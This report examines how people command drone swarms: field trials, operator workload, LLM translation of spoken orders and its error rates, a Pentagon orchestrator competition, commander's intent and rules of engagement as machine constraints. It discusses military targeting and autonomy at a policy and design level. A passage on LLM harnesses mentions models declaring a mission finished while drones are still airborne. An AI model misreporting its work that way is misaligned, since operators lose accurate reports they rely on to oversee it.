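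A tactic saves the operator time because one order covers many vehicles. If the operator spends 30 seconds on a tactic for 20 vehicles, that is 1.5 seconds per vehicle. At that rate, one operator can handle 174 vehicles if each can run unattended for a little over four minutes. The formula assumes that vehicles are alike and independent, so it doesn't work well when they have to cooperate closely or several need help at once. For example, a bomb that disables ten vehicles gives the operator more work than the average suggests.

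Swarms with a single operator also needed other people. RISE's commander decided what the swarm should do, the operator turned those decisions into tactics, and a health engineer watched the network and dealt with faulty vehicles. A field operations officer and eight or nine helpers launched, recovered and looked after the vehicles, and a network specialist from the radio supplier assisted. That is about one person for every 13 vehicles, which would still be a large reduction from the crews of the early 2000s but is far from one person for 174. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to fall as the technology matures. CCAST likewise had one commander directing the swarm, while other people changed batteries during the mission.

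### Measuring the commander's workload

During the field exercises, CCAST's commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, engineers.scot reports. At Fort Campbell, they also wore sensors. An algorithm by Jamison Heard and Adams used readings from the sensors and a noise meter to estimate how much thinking, listening, speaking and physical effort the job required. A separate model supplied the visual load, since the system did not measure eye movements. The algorithm combined the five parts with equal weight and classed a result of 60 or more as overload.

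Of 12,181 workload estimates, 3.2 percent indicated overload. With one estimate every five seconds, the data cover about 17 hours, including a little over half an hour of overload. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently, so the half hour must have consisted of many short peaks. They also report that the commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions. IEEE Spectrum reported that controllers were overloaded only 3 percent of the time.

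The 3.2 percent figure is uncertain. The researchers had trained the algorithm on people doing a different job, supervising a remotely piloted aircraft in a laboratory simulation. They had tested it on several kinds of task but could not build the models needed to check it against this one. The figure also depends on the overload threshold. If a commander in virtual reality is overloaded at 55 instead of 60, the true share could be much higher. An average over whole shifts can also hide critical moments, because overload is most likely when many things go wrong together.

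Only two people took part, and both had helped develop the system. They used the interface for three to eight hours a week and played video games for about as long. Adams and colleagues note that commanders had to be trained, and that cost and safety limited who could take the controls. The result shows that a person can direct a swarm of this size, but not how many soldiers could learn to do it or how long that would take. Adams told The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was a first step toward getting more data, not a final solution.

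A different OFFSET project left even more to the vehicles. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the user marks areas of interest on a tablet without assigning drones to them. Each drone keeps adjusting its path until the time the swarm has spent in each area matches the importance the user gave it. If a market square gets half the weight, the swarm should spend about half its time there. The researchers flew the system in an OFFSET field test and argued that it would spare the operator mental effort, but had not yet tested this. The system resembles Miller's delegation by policy and, like it, has no clear point at which to report failure.

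### What failed in the field

The vehicles limited RISE more than its interface did. Errors in sensing and position estimates kept the ground vehicles from driving precisely enough to get through doorways. The team tried to engage enemies and enter buildings, but the 174 vehicles mostly did reconnaissance, the first of the mission's four phases, where small position errors matter least. The team used 13 different tactics during the exercise, two of them with simulated sensors. Taranta and colleagues expect that better navigation would have required more tactics, especially for assaults, so more capable vehicles would have made the operator's job harder.

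Radio communication was a problem throughout the trials. RISE began with ordinary Wi-Fi, which had large dead zones among the concrete buildings. The team switched to a mesh network, in which vehicles relay each other's messages, but the standard messaging software for robots broke down beyond a few tens of vehicles, so they wrote their own. CCAST vehicles needed line of sight to a base station and lost contact at times. During these gaps, the commander's display showed a vehicle's last reported position.

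At the Fort Campbell site, the operator had to draw no-go zones by hand around trees that were missing from RISE's virtual model. In the CCAST trials, the scenario disabled so many vehicles so quickly that a person had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive the drones. For safety, that person had to wait until most of the drones had landed.

RISE's map partly revealed what a called play hides by coloring each place according to how recently a vehicle had looked at it. Unseen places were dark, and seen ones faded from full color to magenta over twenty minutes. In a joint run by the two contractor teams, the commander used this display to find gaps in coverage and change the plan. Unlike a monitor that follows the plan, the display shows what the swarm has failed to do even when every drone has followed its orders. It doesn't show whether a camera pointed at a wall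 captured anything useful.

### Products and combat use

Several companies now sell software for commanding groups of vehicles, and most public descriptions of it come from the makers. Anduril's Lattice combines information from many sensors in one picture and sends tasks to vehicles, including those made by other companies. L3Harris's AMORPHOUS and Auterion's Nemyx, both introduced in 2025, direct drones of different makes as one group. With these products, the operator gives something like a team play or an objective, and the software divides the work and moves the vehicles. Shield AI's Hivemind works at a lower level of control. It runs on board the aircraft, does the pilot's work and, like CODE, is meant to keep operating without GPS or a radio link.

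The software's makers generally say that a person authorizes attacks and the software does the rest. They also advertise how many vehicles one person can direct, sometimes hundreds or thousands. The OFFSET trials give reason for caution about these numbers, which depend on the vehicles needing little help and on other people launching and repairing them. A buyer would learn more from a comparison like AFRL's test of IMPACT.

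The US Air Force wants uncrewed jets, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics and Anduril built the first two types, which flew in 2025. The Air Force treats the mission software as separate from the aircraft so that it can replace either one. In a demonstration over Nevada in October 2025, organized by the companies involved, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger drone from a tablet in the cockpit. The demonstration involved only one drone and no enemy. A fighter pilot has less attention to spare than IMPACT's operator at a desk, so the Pilot's Associate question of how much a pilot can be expected to say while flying applies here too. The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge is exploring whether pilots and soldiers could speak their orders instead.

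Combat use has involved much smaller groups than the exercises did. In Ukraine, units have reportedly used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer in attacks with about three drones at a time, one to observe and two to drop bombs. The crew chooses the target, and the drones coordinate when each one attacks. This is a team play in which the human decision comes before the attack instead of at each bomb release. The reports come from the company and its users, and no one has published a comparison with pilots who fly the same drones by hand.

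A narrower kind of automation is more common at the front. An operator flies one drone and marks a target on the video, and software steers the drone through the last stretch if jamming cuts the link. The attack can then continue, but each drone still needs a pilot. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties. The estimate covers every kind of drone, so it is not evidence for swarms.

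### The Pentagon's planned command

Taranta and colleagues noted that the US military had no occupational specialty for a swarm operator. The closest they found was the Army's category for operators of a single uncrewed aircraft. That may change with the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. The command, under a four-star officer, is meant to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* that it should begin work late in 2027.

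*Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026) summarizes the two-page memorandum behind the command's announcement. Project Agincourt will move the Pentagon's existing drone programs into the new command, which is to have its own budget and purchasing authority, and dedicated careers for officers and enlisted personnel. The Pentagon must work with Congress on the legislation and aims to establish the command by October 1, 2027. The command would support existing regional commands, such as those for the Pacific and the Middle East.

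For delegation interfaces, careers for operators may matter as much as funding. The OFFSET commanders were engineers who had spent years with their own software, while AFRL's volunteers had a single day of training. A permanent corps of operators would let researchers find out what people with experience between those extremes can do. Ryan also sees an opportunity in closer contact between military units and their suppliers, as in Ukraine, where users and developers revise equipment together. Faster revision has a drawback for operators who call plays, since each software update can change what a familiar play does.

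## Orders in ordinary language, 2023–2026

An operator who calls plays by voice has to memorize their names and settings, which worried the pilots who tried it in AFRL's early work. Large language models could remove much of that burden by accepting orders in the operator's own words. The survey *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025) describes several attempts. TypeFly used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn a typed request into a mission script, and SPINE combined GPT-4 with a map of labeled places to plan from an incomplete description. Researchers have paid less attention to teams. About 39 percent of the projects in *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) used a model to plan for one drone, and about 15 percent used one to plan for several.

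Speech control is older than these models, and noise and accents have always limited it. Frequent recognition errors probably helped discourage IMPACT's operators from using it. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) reviews other experiments. Park and Na (2020) found that noise from sources such as wind and rotors sharply reduced recognition of commands for several drones. Filters meant to remove the noise often distorted the speech. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found that commercial recognizers made significantly more errors with nonstandard dialects and minority speakers. Korayem and colleagues (2021) found a similar loss of accuracy when non-native speakers commanded robots whose software had been trained on native speech.

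Older recognizers often matched speech against a fixed set of phrases, so a misheard command usually just failed. A language model can use context to repair the mistake, for example by turning "drone too" into "drone two" because a number normally follows "drone". But it can also turn a misheard phrase into a valid order that the operator never gave, without any warning.

### From speech to flight

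Suppose an operator says, "Drones two and nine, watch the north bridge until dawn, and stay east of the river." A speech recognizer turns the sound into text. A language model then translates the text into a structured task, a short record with fixed fields for the overwatch play, drones 2 and 9, the north bridge, an end time of 06:10 and a ban on flying west of the river. The planner checks that the drones can do this and works out the routes. The interface reads the task back aloud or shows it on a map, and the drones leave when the operator approves.

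Every later step relies on the translation of the operator's words. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) points out that a failure can occur before any route is planned. It recommends treating a model's output as a candidate for conventional planners to check, because language models do not represent wind, energy use or collision avoidance precisely enough for flight. Those checks stop impossible orders but not feasible ones that differ from what the operator said.

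Ameri and colleagues built the recognition and translation steps for a team of up to five drones. Their structured task has four parts: an action from a list of 13, such as survey, land or abort; a drone or group of drones; optional details, such as a location; and a confidence value between 0 and 1. Software rejects an action that the drone can't perform in its current state, such as landing when it isn't flying. It carries out an order if the confidence is above a threshold, asks for confirmation if the confidence is somewhat lower, and asks the operator to repeat the order if it is lower still. Critical orders such as an abort always need confirmation.

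The confidence value comes from the same model that interpreted the order. When the model corrects a misheard word, it must lower the value by at least 0.1. But if the threshold were 0.8 and the model started at 0.95, a wrong correction could still pass at 0.85. The rule for critical orders gives better protection because it doesn't depend on this value.

### Choosing a play or writing a program

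A model that selects from a fixed list can pick the wrong action or the wrong drone, but it can't invent a maneuver or express an order that the list doesn't cover. The Pentagon's guidance for a 2026 competition, quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, includes an order to hold position and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Ameri and colleagues' list has an action for suspending a task, but none for the condition after "unless".

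A model that writes a program can express the condition, because the program would keep checking the position of each threat and alert the operator when one crossed the line. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) uses generated code to turn one instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. In 255 simulated missions with three different models, the swarm found the incident it was looking for 95.7 percent of the time. That is a high rate for a general method, but a mission could count as a success even if a drone crossed a forbidden area on the way. The researchers plan to study how well people detect errors when they command by instruction.

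Some systems fall between these designs. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026), the model calls approved functions instead of writing code. These functions cover actions such as taking off, flying to a point or reading a sensor, and the model uses each result to choose the next call. *Chat with UAV* (2025) describes a model that writes code for some tasks and calls ready-made tools for others.

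| What the model produces | Orders it can handle | A likely error | How the operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A play from a list, with the blanks filled in | Those that the list covers | The wrong play or the wrong drone | Read the name and the blanks |
| A series of calls to approved functions | New combinations of known steps | A missing step, or stopping too soon | Follow the steps as they happen |
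| A new program | Almost anything that the drones can do | Code that runs but does something else | Read the code or watch a simulation |

The list suits routine orders better, as the last column shows. An operator can check "overwatch, drones 2 and 9" in a few seconds. Checking a program takes much longer and would use up the time saved by speaking the order, just as checking every route uses up the time saved by calling a play. A designer could use the list whenever an order fits it and keep generated programs for missions with time to simulate them first.

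### How small errors add up

The table follows the bridge order through the pipeline. All figures are illustrative and assume that errors are independent and that the operator hears a readback before the drones move.

| Source of the error | Example | Chance of error | Share caught by readback | Chance that the error survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | "Nine" becomes "five" | 3% | 80% | 0.6% |
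| Choice of play | The drones follow the road instead of watching the bridge | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Place | The software picks another bridge | 3% | 70% | 0.9% |
| Limits | The software drops "stay east of the river" | 4% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Details that the software fills in | The end time uses dawn in the wrong time zone | 2% | 60% | 0.8% |

None of the error rates exceeds 4 percent, but the chance that the whole order is right is

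0.97 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 0.87

so about 13 orders in 100 go wrong. The readback reduces that to about 4 in 100. Over a mission with ten orders, the chance that the drones receive all of them correctly rises from about 24 percent to about 64 percent. The readback catches about two-thirds of the errors, yet the operator should still expect a wrong order in roughly one mission out of three.

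Dropped limits make up nearly half of the surviving errors because a missing phrase is harder to notice than a wrong one. If the software reads back the recognized text, the operator hears "stay east of the river" even when the structured task has lost it. The readback should therefore come from the structured task, preferably through a fixed template rather than a sentence written by the language model. "Overwatch, drones two and nine, north bridge, until 06:10, no limits" would let the operator hear the omission.

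A spoken readback also has to be heard over the same noise as the order, so "five" and "nine" may sound alike in both. Showing the two drones and the bridge on a map avoids this. Ameri and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Dunn and colleagues in which sound feedback helped remote pilots make decisions when workload was low, but worsened their spatial orientation when it was high. A busy operator may therefore need the map as well as the spoken readback, if they can look at it.

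Measured errors combine almost as the example assumes. Ameri and colleagues generated spoken orders with software that imitated 14 voices with 11 accents, then passed the recordings, with and without added noise, through OpenAI's Whisper recognizer and a small language model. With clean audio, the model chose the right action 91.5 percent of the time and the right drone or group 75.4 percent of the time. It got both right 70.5 percent of the time, close to the 69 percent expected if the errors were independent. With noise, it got both right 62.9 percent of the time.

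Those results include the model's corrections of misheard words. Without these corrections, both were right in only 50.6 percent of orders with clean audio and 42.5 percent with noise. The recognizer often wrote "read" for "red" and "won" for "one", and once transcribed "Drone four, zoom" as "Drone person". It made the most errors on short commands like "zoom" and almost always got "altitude" right. Designers could therefore avoid many errors by choosing longer, more distinctive names for plays.

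The model also made errors unrelated to sound, confusing "abort" with "suspend" when the order was something like "stop what you are doing". In this system an abort ends the mission and sends the drone home or to the ground, while a suspension leaves it hovering. A readback that gives the consequence, such as "Drone three will return and land", would probably expose this mistake, but one that gives only the command's name might not.

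Ameri and colleagues also counted what they call catastrophic failures, such as turning a garbled order into an abort or a landing. Repairs lowered the rate of these failures from 41 to 15 percent with noise and from 32 to 7 percent with clean audio. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by omitting the addressee from 15 percent of orders and changing 5 percent of harmless orders into critical ones. Some of the synthetic speech was difficult even for people to understand. The researchers' rules require an operator to confirm each critical order, but no operators took part. The study therefore did not measure how many wrong orders people catch on readback, and the benefit of the whole arrangement depends on this.

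### Missing steps and wrong decisions

Iannoli and colleagues tested how models carry a typed mission through to the end after translation. Six models each directed ten simulated drones, with ten runs per mission. For area coverage, the drones had to photograph a 400-by-300-meter rectangle, with or without a planning tool that calculated their positions. In another mission, they had to form a star, and the researchers deliberately gave them long, crossing paths. In the irrigation mission, drones collected readings from four ground sensors, and the model then decided whether to water the field.

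| Model | Coverage with planning tool | Coverage without it (looser test) | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Rarely succeeded | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The models' most common omission was at the end of the mission. GPT 5.2 sent the drones to the planned positions in several coverage runs but often failed to land and disarm them all. With the tool, Grok completed the coverage in all ten runs but left the mission unfinished in three. The researchers had already added software that reminded a model to check the drones if it tried to stop while any were airborne or armed. A fixed rule that kept the mission open until every drone had landed would be more dependable, because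 a model can overlook a reminder.

GPT 5.2's success rate was 20 percent with the planning tool and 100 percent without it. Iannoli and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in how the model used the tool. But the test without the tool was much looser, requiring only that one drone take off, land inside the rectangle and avoid collisions, so comparing the success rates doesn't show how much the tool helped or hurt. The tool did appear to save time for GLM, whose successful runs took about 250 seconds with it and 351 without it. Both times include the flight, so they don't measure how long an operator would wait for the model to respond.

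The irrigation results are more worrying for orders that contain a condition. The rule was to water the field if the average humidity was below 57 percent or the average temperature was above 30 degrees Celsius. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek collected all the readings in 90 percent of their runs but made the right decision in only 40 percent. GPT tended to water fields that didn't need it, and DeepSeek tended not to water fields that did. The rule called for water in about half the runs, so random guessing would have done about as well. Ordinary software can easily compare an average with a threshold, so a safer design would have the model translate the condition once, read it back to the operator, and leave the comparison to conventional code.

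Ten runs per mission give only a rough idea of reliability, since six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 percent. The models date from around the end of 2025, and later ones may do better, so the kinds of error matter more than the ranking. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) explicitly declines to rank its models because it ran only five trials of each mission with its main group. It judged success from flight data, such as the altitudes and positions the drones reached and whether the system rejected the commands it should reject. It never relied on the model's own report, which is sensible because models sometimes declare a mission finished while drones are still in the air.

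Format errors are less dangerous because software can reject them automatically, though this causes a delay, whereas a valid command to the wrong drone looks like any other order. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), language models steered a single drone with only two permitted commands, "Move" and "Turn". The best pairing of a language model with a vision model completed 40 percent of its missions. One model produced valid commands 38 percent of the time, and a DeepSeek model kept writing out its reasoning instead of a command.

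### Models that run without a network

Radio jamming can cut off access to a language model that runs in a distant data center. *Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes three places to run the model: on the drones, on a nearby ground station, or on a ground station with support from the cloud. Smaller models fit more easily on the drones or on a ground station alone, but they are generally less capable.

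How long a drone needs a language model depends on the order. *AERIS* (2026) gives the example of a drone told to follow a road, turn left after a red-roofed building and hover near a bridge. The drone has to match those words with what its camera sees during the flight, so it needs a model on board or a constant link to one. Running a language model for long periods on a small aircraft is difficult. An order such as "overwatch, north bridge" needs translation only once. A laptop beside the operator can do this and send the drones a short record, which a weak radio link can carry.

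Ameri and colleagues ran their small model locally. It chose among 13 actions fairly well but was much worse at identifying the drones. Qwen3 8B, the smallest model in Iannoli and colleagues' study, failed every irrigation run and every coverage run without the planning tool. It also caused far more collisions in the star formation than the other models. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to use small models for translation and leave running the mission to a conventional planner.

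### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The largest public test of spoken orders began on January 13, 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone organization. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million in awards for software that lets a commander direct many kinds of vehicles by voice, text or touch. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, the group's director, wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus. In Miller's terms, these are orders by goal, constraint, stipulation and policy.

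Companies had until January 25 to apply. The challenge had increasingly difficult stages called sprints, and a company that failed one could not go on to the next. Breaking Defense reported that a selected company had to be ready for the first sprint within ten days. Successful companies could move directly to contracts for fielding their software.

The guidance required the software to work over intermittent links and to show the operator the true state of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes a hypothetical officer ordering an underwater vehicle to attack, with an authorization code, and the vehicle acknowledging before it goes. The acknowledgement would prove that the order arrived, but not that the software had understood it. An operator also needs a readback to check that, but a readback produced at the operator's own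 station can be correct even if the drones never receive the task.

Most public information about the competitors comes from Bloomberg, which relied on documents and unnamed people. According to its report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, two selected bids included OpenAI's technology. OpenAI did not bid itself, and a spokesperson said its involvement would be "only cursory". Its partners would use one of its openly available models to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, but not to operate the swarm, integrate weapons or choose targets. In one of those bids, Applied Intuition would supply the interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation the integration, and Noda AI the software that controls the drones.

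SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI also won a place. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* says they were reportedly working on the entire project. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* names Palantir among the companies that advanced.

Google's bid also succeeded, but the company withdrew on February 11. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports, based on records Bloomberg saw, that the decision came after an internal ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of resources. Anthropic proposed using its Claude model to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the drones, without automated targeting, but the Pentagon did not select it. In ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), a person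 familiar with the bid says the company did not think the work crossed its line against fully autonomous weapons, because a human could monitor the system and stop it. That safeguard needs a working radio link, and the Pentagon said in its guidance that the software might not always have one.

The first phase covered only software, and later phases were to use real vehicles. The Pentagon's description of the final stages mentions "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination", which suggests that the software would eventually support attacks. The Los Angeles Times reported that the prospect of putting chatbots and voice commands into weapons platforms had alarmed even some defense officials, who wanted to limit generative AI to translation and keep it from controlling the drones' behavior.

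That limit would prevent some failures, such as a model that makes up a new maneuver or ends a mission early, but a translation error could still send the right maneuver to the wrong place. If the software interprets "east" as "west" in the Pentagon's sample order "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (USVs are uncrewed boats), and the operator corrects it a minute later, the harm is modest. A similar mistake in an order to attack could kill the wrong people, whatever the legal test for using force requires of the person who gave the order. The case for mandatory confirmation is therefore much stronger in the later phases.

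The competition was supposed to last six months but was still unfinished in November. On November 19, the department said it had "advanced" the program and would publish the results when the challenge ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and worked with different vehicles. Neither account gives a score or an error rate.

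The department had apparently named no winners by early December. Max Strasiser, the Navy SEAL who spoke for the orchestrator in November, is also chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, which is setting up the new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that Strasiser co-signed on November 30. Its reported milestones cover careers in robotics, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander by January 7, 2027, but include no date for the orchestrator.

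## Commander's intent and rules of engagement as instructions to machines

Software can translate a spoken order perfectly and still carry out the wrong mission, because commanders leave much of what they want unsaid. Armed forces have the same problem with orders between people. They address it with commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits.

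### How intent works among people

American intent statements usually have three parts, according to Small Wars Journal. The expanded purpose explains how the operation serves a larger effort, the key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, and the end state is the condition the commander wants when the operation ends.

Suppose a brigade holds a town east of a river, and its commander orders a scout platoon to watch the north bridge overnight without being detected. The intent statement adds that the brigade needs an hour's warning if the enemy's reserve crosses the river. During the night, the reserve starts crossing at a ford upstream. The order mentions only the bridge, but a platoon leader who knows the purpose reports the crossing at once and probably moves some scouts to the ford. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* describes the purpose as the enduring part of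 a mission, which keeps guiding action as the tasks change.

Intent matters most when subordinates can't consult their commander. The Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* notes that a commander may lose contact with them until the next lull in the fight. The order therefore needs to give them enough detail to carry on alone and enough freedom to act on their own initiative. The aircraft in DARPA's CODE program were similarly out of contact when their radio link failed.

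Such orders work only among people who already agree on a great deal. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* introduces the 2019 manual on mission command, a style of command that leaves many decisions to subordinates. The U.S. Air Force lists clear intent as one of several principles of mission command, alongside shared understanding, mutual trust, disciplined initiative and prudent risk, and wants its leaders to build all of them into its culture. The platoon leader's training covers much that the order omits. A scout who must stay hidden doesn't take a farmer hostage to keep him quiet, though no commander thinks to forbid it. Miller cites the psychologist Gary Klein's view that people who lack a shared understanding of their tasks and goals cannot communicate intent.

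### Writing intent down for software

In 2000, Harry Funk, Miller and two colleagues presented rules for a battlefield network that set how much each kind of message mattered, an early attempt to give a machine a commander's priorities. Miller describes a refinement that brought the rules closer to what a commander wants. The person requesting data could state how fresh, accurate or detailed it had to be, and the program that allocated capacity got partial credit for partly meeting the request. For example, if a scout's request for a satellite picture is worth 0.8 and a late picture gets half credit, sending it late still scores 0.4, more than the 0.2 for delivering a routine weather report on time.

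These rules record how much the commander values the picture but not what it is for. If the scouts have already found the enemy reserve, nobody needs the picture, yet the request still counts for 0.8 until someone changes the rules. Commanders could group rules into sets for different situations, but this helps only if someone notices that the situation has changed.

Digital order formats record the reason for an order, along with who acts, what they do, where and when. American and NATO researchers began developing one such format, Battle Management Language, in the early 2000s to send orders from command systems to simulated units, and later to robots. Its successor, C2SIM, became a standard in 2020. In these formats, the order for the scouts' mission might read: drones 1 to 4, observe, north bridge, midnight to 06:10, to warn of the enemy reserve.

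Software can easily reject an order that lacks a place or has an end time before its start time, but the reason for an order is harder for software to use. Suppose a commander orders vehicles to watch a bridge to help defend a town. If the record links the watch to the defense and the commander cancels the defense, software can flag that the watch has lost its purpose. But it can't work out that a ford across the same river matters for the same reason as the bridge unless someone has modeled the river crossings.

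Officers also draw their plans. A course-of-action sketch shows units, routes and boundaries in standard military symbols, and soldiers can read their own part in it. Aldridge, Errico and colleagues observe in *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics* that expert programmers need minutes to hours to translate such a sketch into instructions for robots. They are building a toolset called PETAAR to convert such sketches directly.

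In a 2025 pilot study at West Point, 22 cadets, staff and faculty moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation. A sketch showed three phase lines, which are map lines that coordinate the movement of units. With one interface, participants placed a waypoint for every robot at every line. With the other, PETAAR, they placed one waypoint per line, and the robots kept formation by themselves. With both interfaces, participants had to radio a superior at each line and wait for permission to continue.

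Participants who placed every waypoint scored an average of 9.45 out of 12 for formation, and the PETAAR robots scored 12, as their programming guaranteed. Participants also answered 93 percent of questions about the situation correctly with PETAAR, compared with 88 percent without it. Mission time, workload and usability did not differ significantly. Some questions were very easy, such as whether the team had five robots, so the gain in awareness may not carry over to a harder mission.

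The study tested little of the conversion from sketch to orders. Participants read the sketch and copied its phase lines into the software by eye, so the robots received only three points. Participants did not enter the objective or the neighboring unit's route, from which a human reader could see why the robots were crossing the field. Aldridge and colleagues want robots that adapt when neighboring units or the mission change drastically, and the software will need that information for them to do so. The phase lines are useful even without it, because a person can check whether the plan still makes sense each time the robots stop at one.

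### Watching a bridge without being detected

Now suppose the commander gives the scouts' mission to four drones, ordering them to watch the north bridge until dawn without being detected and to report any vehicle that crosses. The planner turns this into three requirements: keep a camera on the bridge for as much of the night as possible, keep the estimated chance of detection below 5 percent, and report every crossing. It finds two plans. The figures are illustrative and assume a thermal camera 640 pixels wide with a 5-degree field of view.

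| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the bridge | 6 km | 2 km |
| Share of the night with the bridge in view | 100% | 95% |
| Estimated chance of detection | 1% | 4% |
| Length of a 7-meter truck in the picture | About 9 pixels | About 26 pixels |
| When a sighting reaches the brigade | After the drones land at dawn | Within a minute, by a short radio burst |

The planner chooses Plan A, which has better coverage and a lower risk. Plan A satisfies every word of the order, but the brigade gets no warning. It learns at dawn that some vehicles crossed during the night, and it can't tell from nine pixels whether they were tanks or civilian trucks.

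The planner's estimate of detection risk can also be too low. If it models only radar, its best route may pass low over a village where people hear the drones and report them by phone. The commander wanted secrecy because an enemy who knows about the surveillance will cross somewhere else, so a villager's call does as much damage as a radar contact.

Adding constraints prevents the failures that the commander foresees. The instruction "Identify each vehicle's type and report within one minute" rules out Plan A. But each new constraint also leaves fewer plans, and a requirement to stay 3 kilometers from every house might leave none. Under Miller's scheme, the planner must then report that it can't comply, so the commander learns that the constraints conflict.

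A planner can catch some failures that the commander did not foresee by asking the commander a question. It could work out the best plan under each plausible reading of the order and ask only if the plans differ. Here it would need to ask only whether reports may wait until dawn. It should ask before launch, since a drone that transmits a question near the bridge risks giving itself away. Soldiers use a similar check called a back-brief, in which subordinates explain an order in their own words before carrying it out. The planner's dashed line on a map is a partial back-brief because it shows the route, but it omits the assumption about reports, so the interface should list such assumptions beside the map.

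Neither remedy helps when the reserve crosses at the ford, because the drones are following the right plan but watching an empty bridge. Miller expected a real-time playbook to monitor events continually and report when the plan was unlikely to serve the larger plan, for example because of headwinds or enemy countermeasures. Here, the software needs a record of the larger purpose and a rule that armored vehicles anywhere east of the river matter. A drone that happened to film tanks near the ford would then break radio silence and send the picture, rather than treat the tanks as background.

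The software could go further and send a drone to follow the tanks, as a platoon leader might send scouts. That would be a mistake if the tanks were a feint to draw attention from the bridge, and the planner cannot account for feints. Reporting the tanks risks much less than abandoning the watch on the bridge, so the machine can reasonably report and let the commander change the plan. Because jamming could prevent the report, the commander must decide before launch whether watching the bridge or following the tanks matters more, and that decision is a small statement of intent.

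### Rules of engagement as constraints

Rules of engagement limit the initiative that commander's intent encourages. They seem well suited to being written as planner constraints, but software can check some of them far more reliably than others.

| Rule | What software can compare | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Stay east of the river | The drone's position and a line on the map | The position, if the enemy jams GPS |
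| Release no weapon before 04:00 | The clock and the time limit | Whether the commander has changed the time since the link failed |
| Attack nothing on the no-strike list | The target's coordinates and the list | Whether the list is complete and up to date |
| Attack only identified military vehicles | A recognition score and a threshold | Whether the score is right, and how high it should be |
| Fire on a person who shows hostile intent | Speed, direction, and objects that look like weapons | What the person means to do |
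| Cause no civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage | An estimate of casualties | What the advantage is worth, and how to weigh it against lives |

The first three rules compare one recorded fact with another. They can fail if the facts are wrong, but not because people disagree about what the rule means. The fourth compares a measurement with a threshold that a person has to choose and defend. The last two require judgment about the particular case. A pickup speeding toward a checkpoint may carry a bomb, or its driver may not have seen the sign, and speed alone can't distinguish the two. Proportionality, the last rule, compares two things that have no common unit.

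Commanders can replace a judgment about whether an attack is justified with a cautious rule that software can enforce. For example, they might forbid all attacks within 500 meters of a village, even though this rules out some lawful ones. But the rule can't establish that an attack farther away is justified, since a family may be camping in the open.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building such rules into armed robots. His "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, is a program between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It allows only attacks that pass two tests.

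The first test compares the attack with constraints that programmers derive from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Some constraints prohibit attacks, and others oblige the robot to attack, such as an order to destroy a certain kind of vehicle in a certain area. The attack passes only if it violates no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. In the second test, the governor estimates the civilian harm from each available combination of weapon and aiming point. It searches for one that keeps the harm within a limit, which rises with the target's military importance. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

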